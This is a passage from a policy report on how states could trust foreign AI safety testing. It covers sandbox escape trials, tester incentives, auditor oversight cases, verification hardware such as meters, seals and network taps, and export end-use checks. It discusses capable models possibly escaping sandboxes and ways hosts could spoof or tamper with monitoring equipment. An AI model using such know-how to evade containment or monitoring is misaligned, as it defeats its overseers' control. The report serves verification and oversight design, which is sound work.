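The accreditor should test these measures by running a harmless program that tries to leave the sandbox, rather than rely on written procedures. It should repeat the trial when the tester starts work on a much more capable model, because that model may be able to escape a sandbox that held earlier ones.

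Clearance addresses a separate risk, that a tester might steal the weights or leak a dangerous answer. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) recommends layers of protection against both insiders and cyberattacks. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank whose study had support from Google, proposes that developers and testers agree on common tiers of access. The checks on staff could follow those tiers. Someone who only asks a public model ordinary questions needs no clearance. Someone who reads a model's answers about pathogens should pass a background check, and anyone who could copy the weights should have government clearance and never work alone.

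A clearance from B's government may not satisfy A's, so the two would need an agreement to accept each other's vetting. Without one, A decides which of B's people may take part and could exclude the most capable. Security rules can also make it harder to keep good records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes could undermine the assessment. One solution would be to keep the full notes in a secure room on the developer's premises, under a lock that neither the developer nor the evaluator can open alone, so that an accreditor with clearance could still read them.

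The accidents of 2026 came from badly configured tests, not disloyal staff, so security clearances would not have prevented them. A host state might still offer its testers' clearances as proof of their quality, because governments already know how to vet people. B should ask for the proficiency results and the containment trials too.

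## Who checks the inspectors?

A skilled tester may still be lenient with the developer that pays it. Somebody else therefore has to check the tester's work, and the tester has to lose more from false reports than it gains from them.

### When does a false report pay?

Suppose a tester gains an amount b from a false pass, perhaps through repeat contracts. There is a chance p that somebody back-checks the report, and a chance d that the back-check exposes the falsehood. If it does, the tester loses F, which includes any fines, damages and lost business. On average a false report then costs the tester p × d × F, so a tester who cares only about money will be honest if

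b < p · d · F

Suppose a false pass is worth $50,000, overseers back-check one report in five, and a back-check exposes nine false reports in ten. A false report then has an 18% chance of being caught, so the penalty, F, has to exceed about $278,000 (50,000 ÷ 0.18) to outweigh the gain.

Governments may prefer raising the penalty to hiring more back-checkers, since raising it costs them almost nothing. But a small firm can't lose more than it owns, and no penalty will deter a tester who knows that nobody will check.

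Exposing a false report is also harder in AI than in many other fields. Two honest institutes can get quite different scores from the same model, so a dishonest tester can blame a discrepancy on the settings. If a back-check exposed only three falsehoods in ten, the penalty F would have to exceed $833,000. Honest testers might then refuse the work for fear that someone would mistake an ordinary disagreement for fraud. If the tester and the back-checker use a protocol agreed in advance, d goes up and honest testers have less to fear.

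Back-checks will usually expose a tester who lies often, so a relying state should probably worry more about a single false report on a very valuable model. If that report were worth $5 million to the tester, F would have to be about $28 million even with the original chances of detection, and many testing firms couldn't pay that.

### Changing who pays: pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat had severe penalties for false pollution reports, but officials barely looked at the reports. From 1996, heavily polluting factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The state could take away an auditor's certificate for filing a false report, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost about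 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the factories for a new arrangement in which factories no longer picked or paid their auditors. Instead, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.

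Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The colleges could not audit these factories themselves, so they weren't competing for the same work. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

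The researchers also back-checked some factories that were still under the old arrangement. Auditors had reported 7 percent of these factories as over the legal limit for soot and dust, but the researchers found that 59 percent were. Across all the pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement reduced such false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better firms signing up for the new arrangement can't explain the improvement.

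Factories under the new arrangement also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and it drops to 0.11 if the highest 1 percent of readings are capped.

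The experiment is strong evidence that the same auditors will behave differently if their incentives change. It can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers didn't test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effect might fade over time, for instance if the back-checkers began colluding with the auditors.

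### A certifier that missed a fraud

In Gujarat, many auditors must have known that their figures were false. A certifier can also help a dishonest company without knowing it, as happened with the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system under European law, but PIP secretly filled implants with industrial-grade silicone instead of the gel it had declared. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received its implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*.

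TÜV argued that its job was to check PIP's procedures, not to test the finished implants. PIP had given TÜV's auditors extensive paperwork for the declared gel and hidden the evidence of the undeclared one. The French criminal courts accepted that TÜV was itself a victim of the fraud, and that finding became final in 2018, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023).

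Civil courts had to decide whether TÜV should have noticed anyway. A French court found it liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed this in 2015, so hundreds of women had to repay damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or go through a manufacturer's business records, but that a certifier with evidence that a device might break the rules had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

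In the view of France's highest civil court, TÜV had such evidence. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that a TÜV company had stated that it checked PIP's records of raw materials. The court held that the company should then have investigated further, and might have discovered that PIP had bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that in February 2021 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence relied on the same discrepancy when it ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, which comes to at least €39 million.

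Three months later, the Paris appeal court set a different limit and rejected the claims of women who had received their implants before September 2006, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). When the highest court ruled again in May 2023, the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the court had definitively confirmed TÜV's liability. TÜV emphasised in its own statement that the court had overturned all or part of the judgments from three appeal courts and sent the case to a court in Lyon, whose decision could itself be appealed.

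Damages on this scale can make F very large, but a certifier considering a careless audit wouldn't have counted on paying them. The litigation was still going on 13 years after the fraud came to light. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a payment due in 13 years is worth about half as much today, and the certifier might also win the case.

An AI tester's contract may limit its role the way TÜV's was limited. If the tester agrees only to confirm that a developer has procedures for monitoring its models, it can honestly issue a favourable report about a company that is deceiving it. The contract should at least require the tester to follow up signs of deception, such as an internal log that lists more security incidents than the developer's safety report. B should also ask which records the tester opened, because the French court based TÜV's duty partly on the records TÜV said it had checked.

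### Inspecting auditors in China

A relying state can also inspect foreign inspectors directly. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit created under a 2002 American law, supervises the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for years Chinese authorities obstructed its work in mainland China and Hong Kong. American investors therefore relied on auditors whose work their own regulator couldn't examine. According to the PCAOB, 15 of these firms signed audit reports in the 13 months to September 2021 for 191 listed companies together worth about $1.9 trillion.

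In 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened the companies as well as their auditors. If China obstructed inspections for three years in a row, companies that used these auditors would no longer be able to trade their shares on American markets. In August 2022 the Chinese authorities signed an agreement with the PCAOB. Under the conditions in PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), the board had to be able to:

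- choose the firms and audits it inspected without consulting the Chinese authorities;
- see complete audit files and keep the information it needed;
- interview anyone who had worked on the audits.

To test the agreement, the PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong, where they spent nine weeks inspecting eight audits by two firms and pursuing separate investigations. It deliberately included the kinds of audits that China had previously refused to show, such as those of large state-owned companies. The inspectors got everything they asked for, and in December the board withdrew its finding that China was obstructing it.

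That decision concerned access, not the quality of the audits. The inspectors had already found numerous potential deficiencies, of a kind the board often finds in first inspections elsewhere. In November 2023 the board fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to PCAOB's *All International Updates*.

Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reports that the board fined a small Hong Kong firm and its only partner $75,000 in 2025 and permanently barred them, partly over audit work for Luckin Coffee. Using the earlier chances of detection, a $75,000 fine would outweigh a gain of at most $13,500 (0.18 × $75,000). The permanent bar was probably the more serious punishment.

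Keeping access also takes effort. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's chairman made his first visit to China in October 2026 and watched inspections in Shanghai, while Washington was increasing its scrutiny of the agreement.

B could ask for similar access to a foreign AI tester's files. Its reviewers would choose the evaluations, read the complete records and interview the staff, but they wouldn't need a copy of the model. They could start with an evaluation that the host state seems reluctant to show, since access to the easy cases proves little. However, reviewers who only read files may miss a careful forgery, so they would still need to repeat some tests. The United States also had leverage over China, because it could make a threat that mattered to Chinese companies seeking American investors. Few countries have similar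 leverage over AI developers.

### Back-checks on arrival

Countries can sometimes inspect a foreign thing themselves when it arrives on their territory. A merchant ship gets its safety certificates from the country where it is registered, or from a private classification society acting for that country. The shipowner pays the society. When the ship calls at a foreign port, inspectors there can board it, check the certificates and look around. If they find a serious problem, such as lifeboats that won't launch, they can inspect the ship more thoroughly and keep it in port until the owner fixes the problem.

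Canada and many European countries coordinate these inspections under an agreement signed in Paris in 1982. They share their results and inspect riskier ships more often. They also publish the records of the countries that register the ships and of the classification societies that certify them, so a society that keeps approving unsafe ships damages its reputation.

Countries that import AI could do something similar by testing a sample of models when they go on sale and publishing the results under the original tester's name. If ten countries each chose 3 percent of reports at random to check, the chance that at least one of them would check a given false report would be about 26 percent (1 − 0.97^10). A tester would also lose more business if all ten countries stopped accepting its reports at once than if only one did.

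Inspectors in a port can open the engine room, though, while B could usually test only the version on sale, with its safeguards on.

### How much does a second tester add?

If B doubts the first tester, it may ask for a second report. How much B learns from it depends on whether the same pressure affects both testers. Some testers may be captured, meaning they serve the developer's interests and pass every model. Suppose 20 percent of testers are captured, 10 percent of models are unsafe, and an honest tester catches 90 percent of unsafe models and passes 95 percent of safe ones.

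Out of 1,000 models, 100 are unsafe. Honest testers examine 80 of these and mistakenly pass 8, while captured testers pass the other 20. Of the 900 safe models, 864 pass. In total, 892 models pass and 28 of them are unsafe, so a model with one pass still has a 3.1 percent chance of being unsafe.

Suppose every model now gets a second test, and honest testers make their mistakes independently. If capture is also independent, only about 8 unsafe models pass both tests, and the risk falls to 0.9 percent. But if both testers are captured whenever one is, the 20 unsafe models that went to captured testers pass again. Pairs of honest testers pass about one more, and the risk falls only to 2.4 percent.

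| Evidence that B has | Chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| No test | 10% |
| One pass | 3.1% |
| Two passes from testers captured together | 2.4% |
| Two passes from independently captured testers | 0.9% |
| One pass from a tester known to be honest | 1.2% |

A third tester captured along with the other two would not reduce the risk. B would do better to make capture rarer. If only 5 percent of testers were captured, a single pass would leave a risk of about 1.7 percent, which is lower than the risk left by two passes from testers captured together under the original assumptions.

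These percentages are assumptions, since nobody knows how many AI testers are captured. But B can ask what the two testers have in common. If the same developer chose and paid both, or if both will need its permission to test the next model, the second report adds less than it seems to. The same is true if one host government can give orders to both. B should look for a second tester with different funding, preferably in a different country.

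### Fees, shares and contracts in AI testing

The Gujarat reforms would be a large change for AI developers, which mostly choose their own testers and often pay them, as Anthropic does with Accenture. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign testers from an approved list and set their fees in advance. A developer could object to a tester that had a conflict of interest or poor security, but it couldn't keep objecting until it got a more lenient one. The fees would have to cover a thorough test, or testers would have the same reason to cut corners as the auditors in Gujarat had.

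Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was for the factories. Very few testers can examine the most capable models, and a new team may need weeks to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time in complex fields where getting to know a client is expensive. Long assignments also give testers time to make friends with the people they are checking, so an AI scheme would need to rotate them eventually.

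A tester that takes no fee isn't necessarily independent. A nonprofit funded by donations may still need the developer's permission to test the next model, and may want early access because publishing the first evaluation of a new model attracts attention and donors. All of this is part of b in the honesty condition. A developer with a legal duty to admit assigned testers couldn't punish an unwelcome report by refusing access.

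Owning shares in an AI developer can bias an evaluator even if nobody offers a bribe. If an evaluator owns $400,000 of a developer's shares and a failed safety test would lower their price by 5 percent, passing the model would save the evaluator $20,000. An evaluator with shares in a rival company would have a financial reason to fail a safe model. Evaluators should disclose any shares they or their close relatives own in AI developers, and take no part in decisions that could affect the value of those shares.

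A complete ban on owning shares would be simpler to enforce but would exclude some of the best candidates. Many people who can evaluate leading models have worked for the companies that build them, and may have been paid partly in shares. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly. Putting them in a trust doesn't help much if the evaluator knows the trust still holds them.

Confidentiality terms can make a false report harder to catch. METR's agreement with OpenAI let the company block some conclusions. If a contract also prevented a tester from showing its files to others, anyone checking the tester's work would have little evidence to examine.

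Brundage and colleagues would let developers correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. They also suggest that the full report could go to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, with a shortened version for the public. For B's purposes, the contract should name the foreign authorities that may see the full report. It should also let the tester report suspected deception to its overseer without the developer's permission.

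A developer could also cancel an evaluation that was going badly. B would then see only the favourable reports, which could mislead it even if they were accurate. Testers could prevent this by registering each evaluation with an independent body before it starts and later recording whether they finished it.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose that governments create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. A government would approve its standards, but the organisation could change its methods as quickly as the industry does. They separately recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of how good the audits are. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations could gain business if governments required more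 audits, though they would also face closer supervision.

Unlike accreditors and registries, such a body would regularly examine finished audits. A tester can have good procedures and be on an official list even if nobody has ever checked one of its reports.

The obvious objection is cost. The PCAOB's budget for 2026 is $362.1 million, according to the SEC (2026), the American financial regulator that oversees it. Most of it comes from a levy, with listed companies paying $280.3 million and brokers and dealers paying $25.7 million. An AI version would have far fewer auditors to supervise, but also fewer companies to share the cost. If it cost $20 million a year and ten developers split this equally, each would pay $2 million. The largest could easily afford that, but a start-up might not be able to, so it would be fairer to base the levy on revenue or compute spending.

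A levy keeps the overseer from depending on any one company, but the companies that pay it can still push for a smaller budget. The PCAOB's levy fell by 18.4 percent in 2026, and the SEC's chairman warned against placing excessive burdens on businesses. If an AI overseer had to cut its back-checks from 20 percent to 10 percent, the penalty needed to deter the same false report would double.

Staff may be harder to find than money. If overseers repeated one evaluation in five, they would need roughly a fifth as much skilled labour as the original testers, and both would recruit from the same small group of people. Reviewing files also takes time. If all 30 PCAOB staff in Hong Kong had spent the full nine weeks on inspections alone, reviewing each of the eight audits would have taken about 34 person-weeks.

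Independence rules make the shortage worse. Suppose specialists switched between developers and auditors after every four years of work and had to wait a year each time. They would spend a fifth of their careers unable to do either job, though they could teach or work for a government while they waited. Shortages also make penalties less believable. If only three firms can test for biological risks, they will know that an overseer may hesitate to bar one of them.

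An AI overseer could save labour by reading the logs of most evaluations and repeating only a few. It should choose some of those at random and the rest from cases where a false pass would do the most damage. University researchers who don't sell evaluations could do some of the back-checks, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The researchers would need secure facilities and access to the models, so a government would probably have to help.

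The overseer could be captured too, particularly if it answers only to the state that hosts the developers. Adding another layer of supervision in A wouldn't solve this if the same government appointed everyone. B has a stronger reason to find false passes, because its own people would suffer from them. B could accept A's overseer on condition that B may choose some evaluations for review and send someone to take part.

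## How can both sides trust the measuring equipment?

If B sends its own people into a data centre in A, they will need instruments to detect most of what goes on there. Suppose they want to measure the power used by a row of chips with a meter. If A provides the meter, B may fear that A has altered it to give false readings. If B provides it, A may fear that it contains a hidden microphone or radio. A could take the meter away to examine it, but could also alter it during the examination.

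A and B therefore need different assurances about the same device. Equipment authentication is the inspector's assurance that the device's measurements and reports are true. Equipment certification is the host's assurance that the device is safe and reveals nothing beyond what the two sides agreed. Some documents use one term for both. The UK Government's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*, for example, defines equipment authentication as approval by both the inspector and the host that equipment meets an agreed specification, can't acquire sensitive information and performs only agreed tasks.

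Each side could examine the meter itself, but whoever has it last can undo the other's work. If A certifies the meter and B then authenticates it, B could add a radio while it has the meter. If they swap the order, A has the last chance to tamper with it. A third examination doesn't solve the problem, because one side still has the meter last.

### Simple parts, seals and shared keys

Both sides could design the device together from parts they understand. A meter that adds up electricity use needs far simpler electronics than an AI chip. Harack and colleagues note that specialists can reliably photograph the circuits of older chips with large features and a single layer. A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to inspect all of them without destroying the chip. Nobody knows how to prove that two such chips are identical either, so finding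 no tampering in one is only weak evidence that another is safe to trust.

Publishing the design lets outsiders look for mistakes as well. Harack and colleagues suggest large cash prizes for anyone who finds a serious flaw. But an intelligence service that finds one may prefer to keep quiet and use it later. Publishing the design also doesn't show that the factory followed it.

Once both sides are satisfied with a device, they have to keep it unchanged. A seal or tamper-evident case is meant to leave a visible trace if anyone opens the device, though it doesn't stop them from opening it. One cheap seal is glue mixed with glitter. The flakes settle in a random pattern that is very hard to copy, so an inspector can photograph the seal and check it against the photo on the next visit. Seals are routine in nuclear inspections, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation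 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI, cites more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities.

Relying on seals alone is risky when the opponent is a state. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, doubts that anyone will soon make hardware that reliably reveals tampering by a highly capable adversary whose methods are unknown. He would add cameras, sensors or guards for as long as the equipment is in use.

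Joint custody gives each side fewer chances to tamper with the equipment. The United States and the Soviet Union used it under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The treaty's inspection protocol let the host examine the inspectors' equipment on arrival, in their presence, to make sure it couldn't do anything unrelated to the inspection. If the inspectors left equipment at the airport between visits, it stayed in tamper-proof containers in a secure store that neither side could open alone.

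### Choosing devices at random

Random selection avoids the problem of who had the device last, because nobody uses the devices that the other side has examined. Suppose B brings ten meters that are supposed to be identical, and has hidden radios in two of them. A chooses three at random, takes them apart and throws them away. The chance that A finds at least one radio is

1 − C(8,3)/C(10,3) = 1 − 56/120 ≈ 53%

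Here C(10,3) is the number of ways to choose three meters from all ten, and C(8,3) the number of ways to choose three from the eight honest ones. If A finds nothing, the two sides pick one of the other seven meters at random for installation. B's overall chance of getting a radio into the data centre undetected is 13 percent (56/120 × 2/7). B is therefore about four times as likely to be caught as to succeed, and may decide not to try.

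A would have to dismantle, and so lose, seven of the ten meters to have more than a 90 percent chance of finding a radio. The calculation also assumes that A recognises every altered meter it dismantles. If its engineers miss half of the alterations, dismantling three meters gives A only a 28 percent chance of finding a radio.

Neither side should control which meter is chosen. They could each write down a digit in secret, reveal the digits together and use the last digit of the sum to pick a meter. The choice is random as long as at least one side picked its digit at random.

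Sampling works poorly when one altered device is enough to do the damage. If one of a data centre's 1,000 devices has been altered and the other side dismantles 30, it has a 3 percent chance of finding the altered one. Harack and colleagues conclude that inspecting finished hardware can't protect a system that a single modified component could compromise. Sampling is more useful against a cheat who would have to alter many devices.

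After installation, the inspector, B, could also remove a few randomly chosen meters each year and look for signs that A had altered them. A may object that a meter could have stored secrets while it was in the data centre, so it would be better to use meters with no permanent memory or to dismantle them on site with both sides watching.

### X-raying missiles at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. One stage of the SS-25 looked much like a stage of the SS-20 from outside, and missiles left the plant in closed canisters. The treaty therefore let American inspectors monitor the plant's exits for up to 13 years and look inside up to eight canisters a year.

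The inspectors could also take images through the canisters, and the United States built a large X-ray machine called CargoScan to do this. The Soviet Union had reason to limit the images, since an X-ray could reveal design details of a missile it was allowed to keep. Harack and colleagues point out that work on the verification technology began years before the treaty was signed, partly because each side needed methods that protected its secrets.

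The equipment still caused a dispute in March 1990, shortly after CargoScan was ready. Soviet officials objected to the procedures for operating it and sent three missiles out of the plant without letting the inspectors scan them. The American government called this a violation. The two sides later agreed on the procedures, and scanning went ahead. The inspectors had a working machine and a treaty right to use it, but the host could still delay inspections by arguing over operating details. An agreement on AI should probably settle operating procedures before anyone ships equipment.

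The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, where more was at stake (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Governments could similarly try out measuring devices in commercial data centres before asking to put them in military ones.

### Getting a yes or no from a secret object

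An X-ray image of a nuclear warhead may reveal too much to the inspector. An information barrier uses equipment and procedures so that a device can measure something secret but display only an agreed result, such as yes or no. Britain and Norway began building one together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and both countries had to avoid passing on knowledge that could help anyone make them.

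One device for inspecting nuclear warheads measures the gamma rays from their plutonium, which form a pattern that depends on its mix of isotopes (forms of the same element with different masses). Weapons-grade plutonium contains a high proportion of plutonium-239. A country may regard the exact mix in its warheads as secret, so the device reports only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold.

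That threshold has to stay fixed. If an inspector could change it and measure again, each answer would halve the range of possible ratios, and ten answers would narrow it to 1/1,024 of its original size.

Inspectors who see only a yes or no, and not the underlying data, also have trouble telling whether the device is broken or rigged. They can test it on samples whose composition they know, but a dishonest host might have added a switch that changes its behaviour after the test.

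The British and Norwegian team made the device light and battery-powered, using ordinary commercial components. They wrote two versions of its software because they wanted to know which would be easier to authenticate. Both did the same calculation, but one was written in a high-level programming language and the other in assembly code, which is closer to the instructions the processor carries out.

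Norway and the United Kingdom tested the device in 2012 on plutonium samples of hundreds of grams at Dounreay in Scotland, according to their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). They then changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and tested the device again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. It could confirm the presence of weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the two governments stressed that it was a research tool and would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

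Britain and Norway also practised inspections, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed host and Britain an inspector without nuclear weapons. In June 2009 British inspectors visited a mock dismantlement site in Norway, where the team tried out two prototypes of the technology. The UK Government (2010) describes this as its first field test.

The countries swapped roles in December 2010, and the exercise went less smoothly. It took place at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, in an area not used for dismantling real warheads. The Norwegian inspectors had to get to know a storage site and plan how to use seals and a radiation detector there. For security reasons, the hosts wouldn't provide building plans or explain how the warhead containers were made. They also described the building ambiguously, and the inspectors misunderstood its purpose.

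The inspectors couldn't judge whether their seals would work without details of the container. They also knew too little about the building to rule out that the host could "spoof" the detector, making it give a false reading without touching it. They left without a suitable inspection plan. Similarly, an accurate meter in a data centre could miss some of the power used if A ran a second cable around it, so B needs to know about the building as well as the meter.

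Fire and explosives safety rules also restricted what the inspectors could do and how long they could stay. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that host and inspector should agree on detailed procedures in advance, including how to protect the equipment during delivery, use and removal. They found that authenticating equipment to both sides' satisfaction, and then keeping track of it, was complicated and slow.

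Even close allies can disagree over how to check measuring equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes the confusion and friction that developed during a warhead dismantlement exercise Britain and the United States ran in 2010 and 2011. The team playing the inspectors hadn't expected to have to justify certain authentication tasks. An unexplained request to open a device or run an extra test can look like spying to the host.

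### Sharing cameras in European nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, both inspect civilian nuclear plants in the EU. Since a partnership agreement in 1992, they have shared some cameras, seals and measuring instruments, which saves money and spares the plants a duplicate set. Each still has to reach its own conclusions, so the IAEA can't rely only on Euratom's account of what a camera recorded.

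If a camera adds a digital signature to each image, both inspectorates can check that nobody has changed their copies, but someone could still have put a photograph in front of the lens. If the inspectorates share a camera and it breaks, both can be left without a record.

Rival states would find it harder to share equipment in this way. The IAEA and Euratom are both inspectors, and neither has a reactor to hide from the other, but in an AI agreement, the country that helped look after a meter might also own the data centre being measured.

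### Devices for a data centre

B might want to put devices in A's data centre, such as a power meter or a network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable. Either device could give B some evidence of how A is using its chips, but it could also leak A's secrets.

Harack and colleagues warn that power readings taken 1,000 times a second from a chip running an AI model can reveal data, even if the chip uses confidential computing. Totals over longer periods don't pose the same danger. A would therefore want proof that the power meter can't take fast readings. Limiting it in software wouldn't be very convincing, because someone could change the setting. Both sides could more easily check a simple electrical filter that smooths out rapid changes before they reach the meter.

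Network taps are harder to certify because they handle the data itself. In Cankaya's design, the tap hashes the traffic and sends B only the hash, while A keeps the full record. B can later pick hashes at random and require A to put the matching data into a secure test environment, which would reveal only the agreed result.

The design does not need a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya assumes that each country will trust only processors it made itself, however carefully it has inspected the others. *If you can't trust then verify* explains how the two sides' electronics can work together without touching. An optical splitter, a passive part with no electronics, divides the light in a fibre-optic cable so that each side's computer receives the same signal. Everything that leaves the building also goes through a splitter, so A sees everything B's equipment sends out. A has the original traffic,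 so it can calculate the hash the tap should have sent and will notice any extra data.

Cankaya would also have B install sensors to monitor A's servers for suspicious radio or sound signals. These sensors could send B only an alarm, which would make them a kind of information barrier.

This is a promising way round the double problem, but it has a drawback for smaller countries. If B has no chip factory, it can't make its own trusted processor and must borrow one from an ally, so it again relies on somebody else's check. Harack and colleagues think devices outside the AI chips could often be made with older manufacturing methods, so B may not need a very advanced factory. They also suggest running three recorders side by side, one from each party and one from a credible third party, and alerting everyone if the results differ.

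But a mismatch could come from sabotage, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, and the mismatch alone wouldn't show which. Cankaya worries that a cheat could pass off tampering as a malfunction, while an inspector who treated every fault as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. The parties would have to measure how often equipment fails without tampering and agree on who investigates failures.

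Software is easier to examine jointly than hardware. Lawfare reports that in the pilot Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran with the nonprofit OpenMined, the parties could inspect the code before it ran but still had to trust the hardware.

### A place to examine equipment together

Harack and colleagues mention a hardware verification facility, a neutral site that both parties have checked and where they could handle sensitive devices. They bring it up mainly for AI built into mobile equipment such as weapons. The parties might load an approved model onto a device there and record the model's hash for later checks.

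A and B could also use such a facility for meters and network taps. Both teams would have to examine each device at the same time, so that neither had it last. They would watch each other throughout, and any part that one team wanted to test would stay in view. Both teams would put their own seals on the device before anyone left the room, then take it to the data centre together and watch the installation.

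Even if both teams examine the equipment at the same time, somebody could have rigged the facility's microscopes and test computers. Each team would probably want to bring its own, and the other would want to examine those. Both teams could also miss a flaw that only one government's intelligence service knows about. Jointly run facilities need guards and cameras, and Harack and colleagues point out that it is unclear how two countries could monitor a site with no connection to the outside world. They suggest, among other options, using a flag visible from a distance to send a single yes or no out of such a site.

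No such facility is known to exist. Harack and colleagues consider its use for weapons very uncertain, but possible after several years of focused work if things go well. They are more hopeful about recording devices for data centres, which developers might design, build and install within months with a serious effort, but nobody has yet shown that these devices can withstand a determined state.

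Some of the work has started. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot system with network taps, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. In *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Lucid Computing plans to install verification devices in a working computer cluster and let an independent team attack them. Lucid wouldn't see the attackers' plan in advance, and the results would be published even if they were bad. Both firms are describing their own projects, so a relying state should wait for the attackers' results. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that the field is still tiny and short of people and money.

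Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, if the available methods can't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved devices would continuously confirm that they stayed off. That would be expensive for the operator, but a meter that only has to detect whether a row of chips is drawing power can be very simple, and both sides could take it apart to inspect it.

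## How do exporting states check on AI chips already abroad?

The United States already checks on some American AI chips after they go abroad, while meters and network taps for foreign data centres are mostly still prototypes. Foreign companies want the chips, and American law lets the government attach conditions to their sale, which gives the United States leverage that most relying states lack. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces these export controls. Its checks can help establish where a chip is and who holds it, but reveal very little about what the chip has computed.

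### Visits to the buyer

In an end-use check, an American official visits a foreign buyer to see whether it is a genuine business and is using the goods as it promised. Staff in the United States use trade records, licences and intelligence reports to choose which shipments to check, and try to get the invoice and shipping papers. An export control officer, usually based at an American embassy or consulate, arranges the visit and asks to see the goods. For AI servers, the officer might find them in their racks and compare their serial numbers with the invoice.

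The officer recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor decides the final one. A check is favourable if the buyer has the goods and is following the licence, and unfavourable if there are signs of a violation, such as goods that have gone elsewhere. It is unverified if the officer couldn't complete it, perhaps because the company refused entry or had no office at its stated address.

BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries, covering all kinds of goods. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. Officers posted abroad did about 88 percent of all the checks, and BIS had only 11 such officers, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*, a report on a congressional hearing in February 2026. That is about 147 checks per officer a year, or three a week, often spread across several countries.

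Other Commerce Department staff, including employees of the International Trade Administration, do some of the remaining checks. The main job of these trade employees is to promote American exports, so they may be reluctant to find that an American company's customer is a smuggler. In a review of firearms exports, GAO found that BIS lacked reasonable assurance that these employees were qualified and impartial.

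The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the quality of the checks. It covers 676 checks from the 2022 and 2023 financial years, which mainly concerned the risk of goods reaching Russia or Belarus. BIS rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. BIS argued that a failure rate of almost 20 percent showed the checks were effective. The checks did find problems, but BIS had picked shipments that looked risky, so the rate can't be applied to buyers in general.

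The auditors examined 157 of these checks, including all the unfavourable and unverified ones. In 111 cases, shipping papers or evidence from the visit were missing from BIS's central records. Staff later produced more documents for 79 of them, but for seven they couldn't find anything, not even the officer's report. Supervisors had sometimes approved ratings without seeing the photographs or emails behind them. The staff who chose which shipments to check also had no common method, with one looking at transactions up to a year old and another at transactions up to five years old.

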